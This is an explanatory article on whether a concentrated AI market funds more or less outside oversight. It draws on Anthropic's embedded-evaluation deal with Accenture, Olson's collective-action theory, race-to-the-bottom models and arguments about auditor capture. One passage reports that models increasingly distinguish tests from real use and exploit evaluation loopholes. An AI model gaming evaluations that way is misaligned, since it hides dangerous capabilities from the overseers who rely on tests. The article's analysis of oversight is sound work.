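# Market concentration and privately funded oversight of AI

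## Private oversight, public goods and the shape of the AI market

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means examining an AI system or its developer, reporting the findings, and being able to prompt a correction. Governments pay for some of it with taxes, and companies, customers, investors and donors pay for the rest. People disagree about whether this privately funded oversight is more extensive, or better, when a few large companies hold most of the market.

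Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has become a test case for privately funded oversight. In September 2026 it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the consulting firm Accenture would examine its models from inside the company. Accenture's staff will try to make the models misbehave (red-teaming), assess their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend, and test the safeguards around them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture is also a customer, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that it has the world's largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's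 programming tool.

The company with the highest reported sales in its field has volunteered a large sum for outside scrutiny and given the job to a firm it does other business with. Both facts bear on whether big companies are good funders of oversight.

### What oversight consists of

Outside evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test its models or review its safety practices, can examine only what the developer gives them access to. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer, get more access. Anthropic describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff.

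Overseers with access to a model still have to test it, and testing is getting harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Skilled people need a long time to build a test that still works under those conditions, but others can then copy it easily.

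Someone then has to publish the result, or at least tell a person who can use it. There is no standard yet for what an embedded evaluator may see or how it should report.

The last part of oversight is a consequence, such as a delay, an added safeguard, a lost contract or a fine. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies chose to do this, and most risk management in AI remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

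A developer may be willing to pay for an examination but much less willing to act on the findings if its competitors do not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will take on embedded evaluators by itself but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Shareholders could not easily force it to slow down alone. Anthropic's seven co-founders will direct a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on key corporate matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the company defends concentrated control as a way to reduce the risks of AI.

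### Why much of it is a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Much of what oversight produces fits this definition.

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test its model, and the evaluator finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards and publishes it with a fix. Every rival can immediately try the same prompt on its own models for free, and the public is a little safer. The developer that paid has no practical way to charge its rivals or the public for these benefits.

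The spillover grows as models become more similar. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) warned that the United States risks a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers build nearly identical technology with the same vulnerabilities and blind spots. He was arguing against concentration, but his warning also implies that a flaw in one company's model is a good guide to flaws in its rivals' models, and that a company that pays to find such a flaw gives those rivals valuable information.

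Other parts of oversight are ordinary private purchases. A confidential report that helps a developer fix its product, or a certificate that wins it a contract with a bank, benefits mainly the company that pays. Evaluators' time is not a public good either, since a day spent at one developer can't be spent at another. This suggests that companies will buy confidential testing readily but underspend on publication, shared methods and anything else that mostly benefits outsiders. How much a company's size changes this depends on how much of the benefit comes back to it, and therefore on the shape of the market.

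### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, capital or computing power. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share.

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Take an invented market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

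Now take fifty firms with 2 per cent each:

50 × 2² = 200

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. That number is a little over three for the first market and fifty for the second.

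Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share. Adding the shares of the top four firms would give 100 per cent both for the first market above and for a market in which one firm had 97 per cent and three others had 1 per cent each. The second market's HHI is 9,412. The difference matters for the funding of oversight because a firm with 97 per cent of sales is in a very different position from one with 40 per cent.

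### The AI market in late 2026

Corrigan lists several forces that push the AI market towards a few firms: the organisation of the supply chain, the economics of developing models and the industry's belief that bigger models are better. He also identifies four chokepoints where an established company can hold others back: computing resources, data, access to models, and the channels through which products reach customers. His brief dates from May 2025, and the sums involved have grown a great deal since.

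**Chips and cloud.** The companies that design AI processors, above all Nvidia, and the cloud companies that rent out computing power are at the bottom of the supply chain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud market. *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google about $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing over seven to ten years. The Standard's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with US$81 billion offering* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, and another $5 billion in the third quarter.

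These suppliers are also owners. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies expected to buy shares in a $26 billion private placement alongside Anthropic's listing in November. The HHI treats every firm as a separate competitor, so it does not capture these ties and understates how closely the fortunes of the largest companies move together.

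A frontier developer trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Recent sales figures exist for only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These figures differ sharply in quality because Anthropic reports its own now that it has listed its shares, while OpenAI publishes no accounts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion (company figure) | $10 billion (one unnamed source) |
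| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million (company figure) | $10.9 billion (press reports) |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion at 31 October (company filing) | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |
| Commitments to buy computing | more than $600 billion to nearly $900 billion, depending on the account | about $750 billion (press report) |

Annualised revenue scales recent sales up to a full year, so it exceeds what a growing company has actually earned. OpenAI's quarterly revenue figure comes from one person who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose story was carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Its November figure comes from people "familiar with the matter" in a Wall Street Journal story, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The Standard's *OpenAI trails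 internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify that story. These figures call for caution because the press has already corrected one like them. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) revised earlier reports down to $50 billion.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026, in Russian). Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

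If Anthropic and OpenAI were the whole market in this layer, their third-quarter revenues would imply shares of 63 and 37 per cent and an HHI of about 5,300. But Google, Meta and others also train large models, inside much bigger businesses. If these rivals together sold as much as the two leaders combined, the HHI would be between about 1,300 (with the rivals' half split among a great many tiny firms) and about 3,800 (with one firm holding all of it). The true figure is unknown within a range like that, but even the low end is more than six times the HHI of the fifty-firm market.

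Revenue may also be the wrong measure of which AI company leads the market. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that the number of tokens (small units of text) a company's models process is a better measure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. He has an interest in saying so, because OpenAI charges less per token. Still, his measure is useful for some purposes, because a company that handles most of the world's AI use at low prices could cause widespread harm without having the largest income from which to pay for oversight.

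OpenAI and Anthropic can both afford to fund evaluators. OpenAI reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before its listing at $131 billion. Anthropic's promised $1 billion, spread evenly over five years, comes to $200 million a year, about a quarter of 1 per cent of its annualised revenue in October.

**Applications.** The top layer looks far more dispersed. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Yet the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Model developers also sell their own applications, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, which compete with those of companies that build on their models. Thousands of firms can therefore compete for users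 while paying to use the same few models.

### Open weights and small firms

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so that others can run and alter it without asking permission. Open weights are different from a dispersed market, which has many small firms, though people often talk as though the two were the same. A very large firm may publish its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Corrigan places Meta with Amazon and Microsoft in the "small cadre" of highly capitalised companies that has driven the industry. An industry of fifty small developers that all kept their weights secret would be dispersed but entirely closed.

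Publishing a model's weights changes who can examine and modify it. It doesn't reduce the cost of training, which still falls on a developer with a great deal of computing power. After release, hundreds of companies may host or adapt the same model, each with a small stake in its safety, so a single release by a very large company can create a dispersed market downstream.

How much this matters depends partly on the open-weight lag, which is the time between the appearance of a leading closed model and the publication of weights that match it. Oversight of a handful of closed developers would cover the most capable systems for most of their useful life if the lag were several years, but not if it were a few months. Corrigan observed in May 2025 that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, had released products that rivalled American ones in performance and were more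 competitive on price and accessibility. This suggests that the lag was short at the time. It is weak evidence about late 2026 because both sides have released many models since, and the lag also varies with the task used to compare them.

### The positions in dispute

AT&T is an older example of a dominant company paying for something that benefited everyone. Its monopoly on long-distance telephone calls let its research arm, Bell Labs, pursue basic science with no quick commercial return, which led to the semiconductor, the laser and the solar cell. In Corrigan's account, AT&T also held back inventions, such as the answering machine, that it feared would undermine its business, and many discoveries became usable technologies only after a 1956 antitrust settlement forced it to license its patents. The parallel with oversight is loose. A company may have even more reason to suppress an unwelcome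 safety finding it paid for than an unwelcome invention, because the finding is about the company's own conduct, while the invention threatens only one line of business.

Some expect market concentration to help oversight. In line with the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, they argue that a company with a large enough stake in safe AI will pay for oversight even if its rivals contribute nothing. Critics reply that the same company has the most to lose from an unfavorable report, and will choose, pay and restrict its examiners to protect itself. Others doubt that oversight depends on large companies, and argue that customers, insurers, donors and independent researchers can support it in a market of many firms, or wherever anyone can download a model and test it.

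## The argument that large firms will pay for oversight

The argument that large firms will fund oversight starts with Olson's theory of collective action. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that large groups usually fail to act on a common interest, even when every member is rational and agrees on the goal. Each member would rather the others paid, since it gets the benefit either way. Many social scientists of his day had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it together.

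In Olson's theory, a group is more likely to provide a collective good if it is small or if one member has far more at stake than the rest. A concentrated industry can meet both conditions.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

In a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from the shared good that it would pay the whole cost rather than go without. Olson presumes that such a group will get the good, perhaps without any organisation.

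In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but the group is small enough for each member to notice whether the others contribute. The members get nothing without some coordination, and Olson thought theory could not settle whether they would agree to split the cost.

A latent group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes. Its members pay only if they have a separate reason to, such as a penalty for staying out or a reward only for those who join. Olson calls these selective incentives. A trade body would offer one if it let only paying members use its safety label.

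He applied the same reasoning to firms. A higher price benefits every seller in an industry, but a firm will hold back its own output to keep the price up only if its share of the gain covers the sales it gives up. If a 1 per cent cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4 per cent, a firm needs a quarter of the market before holding back is profitable. The size that makes a firm willing to pay for the industry's safety therefore also makes it willing to raise the industry's prices, which is a problem for anyone who welcomes large firms as funders of public goods.

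### When one firm pays alone

A member will pay for the shared good by itself if

F × V > C

where F is the member's share of the group's benefit, V is the benefit to the whole group and C is the cost.

Suppose a year of outside testing costs 20 and is worth 100 to the AI industry, because it prevents accidents that would drive customers away. A firm that receives 40 per cent of the benefit gains 40, so it pays and comes out 20 ahead. A firm with 15 per cent gains only 15 and doesn't pay. But two firms with 15 per cent each could split the bill, each paying 10 to gain 15. Neither would pay alone, so each knows that the testing stops if it drops out.

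If the market were instead split among fifty firms with 2 per cent each, at least eleven would have to share the cost equally before each contributor gained more than it paid. Any of them would do better still as one of the thirty-nine that paid nothing. Unless something else holds them to an agreement, none of the firms will pay.

The size of the largest share matters more here than the HHI. A market with one firm at 40 per cent and sixty at 1 per cent has an HHI of 1,660, almost the same as the 1,667 or so for a market of six equal firms. In the first market the largest firm will pay for the testing on its own, but in the second no firm will, because each gains less than 17. Olson argues more generally that, of two groups with the same number of members, the more unequal one is more likely to provide for itself.

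If the testing cost 1 instead of 20, even a firm with 2 per cent of the benefit would gain by paying for all of it. The argument for large funders is therefore strongest for oversight that is expensive relative to the industry's benefit from it, such as years of work on new test methods, and weak for routine checks. It also gets weaker as the industry grows, unless the cost of oversight grows as fast.

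A firm's share of the benefit may differ from its share of sales. Amazon and Google partly own Anthropic and supply it, so they would lose money on a disaster at Anthropic even if their own models were unaffected. Olson's formula also leaves out what a firm expects to lose if the oversight finds fault with it.

### Why the leader buys too little

Olson's condition determines whether a firm buys any oversight, but how much it buys depends on what each additional unit is worth to it. In the invented figures below, each round of testing costs 20 and finds less than the round before.

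| Round of testing | Gain to the leader (40 per cent) | Gain to the industry | Gain to society, industry included |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 100 | 500 |
| Second | 24 | 60 | 300 |
| Third | 16 | 40 | 200 |
| Fourth | 6 | 15 | 75 |

The leader buys two rounds and stops, because the third would cost it 20 and bring it only 16. Three rounds would be best for the industry as a whole, and all four would be best for society. Society gains 500 from the first round, but the leader counts only 40 of that.

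Even a monopolist would fund too little oversight. It would buy the third round because it receives the industry's entire gain, but it would refuse the fourth, which costs 20 and brings it only 15. Concentration can align a firm's interest with its industry's, but it doesn't make the firm account for harms to people outside the industry, which may be most of the harm from AI.

Smaller firms free-ride. A firm with 30 per cent of the benefit would have bought the first round itself if it had to, but once the leader has paid for two rounds, a third is worth only 12 to the smaller firm, so it spends nothing. Olson called this a tendency for the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might help explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. The leader can't easily make smaller firms contribute by threatening to cut back on testing, because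 it would lose more than anyone else.

A privileged group can also fail to act. If two firms would each be willing to pay alone, both may hold back, hoping the other will pay. Olson doubted that they would keep making this mistake forever. But when the industry releases new models every few months, even a short delay could leave several models untested.

The argument also depends on whether firms see oversight as a shared good. Olson observed that the firms in an industry want fewer rivals when they are selling, but as many allies as possible when they are lobbying for a tariff. Public trust in AI is like the tariff because one company can benefit from it without taking anything from another, whereas companies compete to be seen as safer than their rivals, just as they compete for sales. A company that pays for testing to win customers from its rivals may still do some good, but it would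 have just as much reason to pay in a much less concentrated market.

### Fewer rivals and less pressure to cut safety

A company that pays for an examination must also be willing to accept delays because of the findings. Supporters of concentration argue that companies can accept delays more easily when they have fewer competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of the problem.

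In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

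Take the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Against this, it adds a risk of ε to the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

as long as this is below 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. More teams also mean more danger when every team knows every other team's capability.

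The result can reverse when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, so that skimping on safety can make up for a large gap in skill, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. If µ is raised to 5, so that skill counts for much more, the same change lowers the risk from 3 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

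In this model, lowering the enmity between teams is an alternative to mergers. In the first version, the number of teams and their enmity affect safety only through their product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1. Agreements that make companies less afraid of losing could therefore have the same effect as reducing the number of companies. This fits Mowshowitz's reading that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

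In the model, the race is also safest when teams know nothing about one another's capabilities. This is a problem for oversight, because an evaluator that publishes capability scores tells every developer how close its rivals are. But the model contains no evaluators, so it leaves out the cases in which an evaluator catches a team skimping on safety. It also assumes a single race that one team wins outright, whereas AI companies now keep releasing competing systems. The model gives a reason to expect less corner-cutting in a concentrated industry, but it offers little evidence about who would pay an overseer.

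### What a profitable firm has to lose

Another argument comes from banking. A bank that fails loses its charter value, which is what its licence to go on earning profits is worth. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Every bank paid the same rate for insurance however risky it was, which rewarded risk-taking. Keeley hypothesised that banks mostly resisted this incentive while their charters were valuable. When competition cut into their profits, they had less to lose, so they bought riskier assets and held less capital against losses. Keeley (1988), in a working paper of the same title, tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986 and found that risk rose as charter values fell.

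Suppose a gamble has an even chance of earning a bank 20 or destroying it, and the insurer repays the depositors if the bank fails. If the bank's future profits are worth 50, it loses 15 on average by gambling (10 minus 25). If competition reduces those profits to 10, it gains 5 on average (10 minus 5), so it has a reason to gamble.

Several later studies also found that banks with valuable charters take less risk, though the results are mixed. The evidence that competition makes banking less stable is weaker. Some economists argue that competition makes banking more stable, because banks with market power charge more for loans and so push their borrowers into riskier ventures. The terms of the deposit insurance also matter, because a bank that pays for its own risk has less reason to gamble, however much competition it faces.

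Applied to AI, the argument is that a company with a secure and profitable future will spend money to avoid a catastrophe that would end that future. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so they mostly stand to lose profits that investors expect later. The prospect of those profits can still make a company careful, but it can also make a company hurry if its managers believe the profits will go to whichever company is first.

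A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Its shareholders lose the same amount in any accident that bankrupts it, even if one such accident does a hundred times as much harm to everyone else as another. A larger company has more to lose, so it takes account of more of the damage, but the worst accidents can still do far more damage than the company is worth.

### One provider and many customers

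*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models who pays for safety when one company supplies an AI system to several competing businesses. The paper's example is travel agencies that use the same chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers rather than the provider. The provider cares about such accidents only because agencies will pay more for a safer chatbot.

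The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each of the m customers over an access fee. The customers then decide how much safety training to add for their own use, and finally they compete for sales. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns, and the customers' own data suits their needs better than the provider's general data.

The provider's return on safety spending rises with the number of customers, m, because it trains the model once and collects from every customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a round of training costs 30 and saves each customer 10, and that the provider can bargain for half of that saving, or 5 per customer. With eight customers it would collect 40, which covers the cost of training, so it goes ahead. It wouldn't do so with only four customers, because it would collect just 20.

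Those four customers would have saved a total of 40, more than the training cost. All five companies could have been better off, but the provider has to spend before it bargains, and each customer bargains only for itself. Tsoy identifies this as a collective-action problem, much like the one Olson described. The provider may therefore spend less than would be best for the industry's profits. It spends more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by the token, because per-token fees raise its customers' costs and reduce their sales.

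Competition among the customers gives each one a reason to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer and therefore cheaper service takes sales from rivals. But competition also shrinks each customer's profits, which reduces the amount worth spending to protect them. The net effect depends partly on how similar the customers' products are. As products become more alike, a customer's own safety target first falls and then rises.

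The effect of adding customers also depends on how many there already are. When there are few, each adds to the provider's training until total safety reaches that customer's target. If the provider does more, the customers do correspondingly less, and total safety doesn't change. Adding a competing customer at this stage lowers the target, so safety falls. Once there are enough customers, the provider's training alone exceeds their target and they stop adding to it. The provider then determines total safety, and each new customer raises it.

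Tsoy's main model has only one AI developer, so m is not the number of developers. His result favours a developer with many customers, which isn't quite the same as a concentrated market. In an appendix, he considers several providers. He argues that if customers could switch freely, providers would undercut one another until none earned anything from its customers and all but one left. If switching is costly, several can survive. Competition then lowers the fees but leaves safety spending unchanged, and he concludes that the number of providers should make no qualitative difference.

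That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how the provider earns its return. If five providers each served a fifth of the customers, each would earn a fifth as much from the same safety training, so some training that a single provider would pay for would no longer be worthwhile. The conclusion holds only if dividing the customers does not weaken the incentive to pay for training, and the appendix does not analyze this case.

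The same appendix seems to give two answers about open-weight models. It first states that they give customers an alternative, which lowers fees but doesn't affect investment. It then derives a total level of safety that is generally lower in the open-weight case, because customers no longer benefit from the provider's training. The two statements are compatible if the first describes customers who use the open model only to negotiate a lower fee for the closed one, and the second describes customers who switch. On that reading, open weights do little harm to safety spending unless many businesses adopt them.

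Tsoy's model leaves out much that matters for oversight. It covers everyday errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, but not catastrophic risks. He assumes that customers are alike and that access to AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest, and he does not test the model on data. Above all, the spending he studies goes into making the AI safer, and nobody in his main model examines the provider or publishes findings. A trusted outside report might raise access fees in the same way as safety training does, but a bad report could lower them, a risk the company doesn't take when it pays for safety training.

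### Concentrated profits as a source of money

Large firms may also matter simply because they have more money that somebody could spend. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) examines how capable AI would have to become before the income from it could fund a large public payment, set at $12,000 a year for every American adult, or about 11 per cent of national output. In the paper's central estimate, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation on the tasks that machines can do.

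Concentration lowers that threshold. In his formula, market power creates extra profit equal to a share θ/ε of output, where θ is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when prices rise. If ε is 1, a market with an HHI of 3,000 would produce extra profits of 30 per cent of output, and a market of fifty equal firms would produce 2 per cent. Most of the fall in extra profit happens between one firm and a handful, so going from ten firms to twenty-five changes little.

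Nayebi warns that the same concentration may worsen welfare by locking customers in and making governments dependent on a few suppliers. His formula doesn't measure welfare, so it can't show whether the extra revenue would be worth the harm. He is also describing money that a government collects and redistributes, not profits that companies keep. Those profits make oversight easier to afford, but affording it is hardly the obstacle for Anthropic or OpenAI, and the profits don't give a company any reason to consider benefits to other people.

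## The argument that firms weaken the oversight they pay for

Critics of company-funded oversight think the most important factor is one that Olson's condition leaves out, the loss a company suffers when the examiner finds something wrong. They argue that a large AI company may pay for plenty of oversight, but will choose kinds that can't harm it much and use its position as the customer to weaken the rest.

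### Three kinds of oversight

The argument is strongest when it separates oversight by whom it protects.

Some oversight protects the payer from faulty products. A developer hires testers to find out whether its programming tool deletes customers' files, reads their report in confidence and fixes the tool. Other oversight protects the industry from scandal. Companies agree on common tests or warn one another about hackers, so that one company's accident doesn't drive customers away from all of them. A third kind protects the public from the payer. The examiner looks for problems the company would rather not make public, such as evidence that a model is too dangerous to release on the planned date. Its work can prompt a correction that costs the company money.

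A single test can serve all these purposes. For example, testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons protects the developer, its industry and the public, but their interests diverge when a bad result would delay the launch.

A larger company has a stronger motive to protect its products and the industry, as Tsoy's model and Olson's theory imply. But it also has more to lose from a strict examiner. If a month's delay to a new model cost Anthropic 5 per cent of that month's sales, it would lose about $340 million at its October rate of revenue, well above the $200 million a year it has promised for Accenture's evaluations.

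Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, makes a similar distinction in the market for evaluations, which test what models can do and tend to do. Services that check for a narrow range of faults find buyers without help because they serve companies' short-term commercial interests, but evaluations of broader safety risks need political support, such as grants, government contracts and rules that use their results. Leicht gives no sales figures for this observation, but it fits the theory's prediction.

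### Adding exposure to the example

A company's exposure is what it expects to lose if the oversight it pays for finds fault with it. With exposure E, the condition for paying alone becomes

F × V > C + E

In the earlier illustration, a year of outside testing cost 20 and was worth 100 to the industry, so a firm with 40 per cent of the benefit came out 20 ahead. Suppose the testing is strict and has a 30 per cent chance of finding something that costs the firm 100, an expected loss of 30. The firm would net 40 − 20 − 30 = −10, so it declines. A milder examination covers fewer risks and stays confidential. It also costs 20 and is worth only 60 to the industry, but the firm's expected loss from its findings is 2. The firm would net 24 − 20 − 2 = 2, so it buys the milder examination.

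Whether a larger firm would choose strict testing depends on how exposure grows with size. If exposure stays at 30, strict testing is worthwhile for any firm with more than 50 per cent of the benefit. If exposure is instead 75 times the firm's share, which still gives 30 for the 40 per cent firm, strict testing is worthwhile only above 80 per cent.

| Firm's share of the benefit | Net gain from strict testing, exposure fixed at 30 | Net gain from strict testing, exposure 75 times the share | Net gain from mild testing, exposure 2 |
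|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | −10 | −10 | 2 |
| 60 per cent | 10 | −5 | 14 |
| 80 per cent | 30 | 0 | 26 |
| 100 per cent | 50 | 5 | 38 |

Both thresholds assume that the firm has no milder option. A firm with 60 per cent of the market and a fixed exposure would gain 10 from strict testing but 14 from mild testing, so it would choose mild testing. It would prefer strict testing only if its share were above 70 per cent. If exposure grows with size, even a monopolist would prefer mild testing.

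These figures are invented, so they can't show how any real company would behave, but they suggest that the disagreement is about how much of a company's exposure grows with its size. Lost sales probably grow with size, while the cost of retraining a faulty model doesn't have to. The larger the share that grows, the weaker the case for relying on large companies to fund strict oversight.

A firm's refusal of strict testing is also poor evidence that the testing isn't worth having, because some of what the firm would lose, such as customers who switch to a competitor, would go to another company.

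### How a paying company can shape the result

A company that agrees to pay for oversight can still reduce its exposure. In a client-pays arrangement, the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner, so it can pick someone sympathetic. Auditors who know that the company can hire somebody else also have a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be. The companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September 2026 have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026, in Czech). An independent committee is then due to meet by 31 January 2027.

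The company can also set the scope of the examination. An examiner who may test only for offensive language won't discover that a model can break into computer networks. Even if the scope is broad, the company can deny access to models, records or staff. A right to examine everything does the public little good if the company can keep the report secret.

Companies don't always want reassuring results, though. Leicht points out that a finding that a model can do something dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Developers can promote such findings through the access they give evaluators and what they highlight in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Media interest also pushes evaluators toward such findings. Evaluators may therefore produce too many dramatic demonstrations of what a model could do and too little work on how often it would do it. Leicht warns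 that if alarming results keep appearing and companies release the models anyway, people will learn to ignore such results.

Repeat business puts more pressure on an examiner when the market is concentrated. An examiner with fifty equal clients loses 2 per cent of its income if one leaves, but an examiner with two loses half. Accenture is also a customer of the company it examines, which further complicates its position. Individual examiners may hope to work for the developer later, and in an industry with few developers they have few other potential employers. Most of the evidence on whether such pressures change what examiners report comes from other industries. Contracts can reduce some of these pressures, for instance by guaranteeing a right to publish.

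Donor funding means evaluators don't depend on a paying client, but it creates other conflicts of interest. Leicht notes that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, which gives opponents an easy criticism.

### Political influence and capture

Capture occurs when oversight or regulation shifts towards the interests of those it is meant to check. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter definition for government policy. They count an outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers, so influence that leads to good policy doesn't qualify.

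They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States, and asked which channels of influence mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety policy as a starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
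| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Treating only the engineers who build AI as experts on its risks |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |

Capture of private auditors came lower on the list, but some interviewees raised it. One observed that auditors attend the same events as the companies they assess, and might absorb the industry's outlook without being pressured. Several experts also worried about agenda-setting, such as companies announcing voluntary safety measures partly to show lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary. On that view, a company could benefit from paying generously even for honest evaluations, if the spending helped keep oversight voluntary.

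Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The counts also show only which channels the experts considered important, not how much each one changed policy. Wei and colleagues add that regulators need industry's technical knowledge, so shutting companies out would have its own drawbacks.

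Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes how market power becomes political power. Politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes. An industry's ability to deliver them depends on how many people work in or around it, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has and whether its supporters live in places that decide elections. Regulators need time to learn what harm a new technology does, and the industry gains political strength in the meantime. By the time regulators know which rules to write, they may no longer be able to pass them. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which used the wealth of its largest firms to become the biggest political donor of the 2024 American election cycle.

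But Callander's chapter also contains a point in favour of concentration. His work with Li, which he cites, found that policymakers have more difficulty getting AI firms to reveal what they know about harms when there is more competition. Breaking up the industry might therefore reduce its political power but make this information harder to get. Callander hopes that firms with opposing political interests would reveal information as they lobbied against each other.

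In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report that political action committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the AI safety question in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Schneier and Sanders regard both positions as marketing, because both companies profit from the idea that their products are powerful enough to need controlling. They worry more that trillion-dollar companies will use their wealth to override what voters want. Their essay is mainly about data centres and political power and doesn't discuss auditing. The spending is good evidence that large AI companies can afford political influence, but it is weaker evidence that the companies want the same thing, because the campaigns opposed each other. Schneier and Sanders infer the shared motive from what each company stands to gain.

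### Oversight as a barrier to entry

Large companies may also welcome oversight because it costs their smaller rivals a larger share of revenue. Suppose every developer must pay $5 million a year for an independent audit. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one with sales of $50 million.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this raising rivals' costs and uses the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to explain how it could happen in AI. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Similarly, sincere safety campaigners could provide the moral case for rules that mainly help established AI companies.

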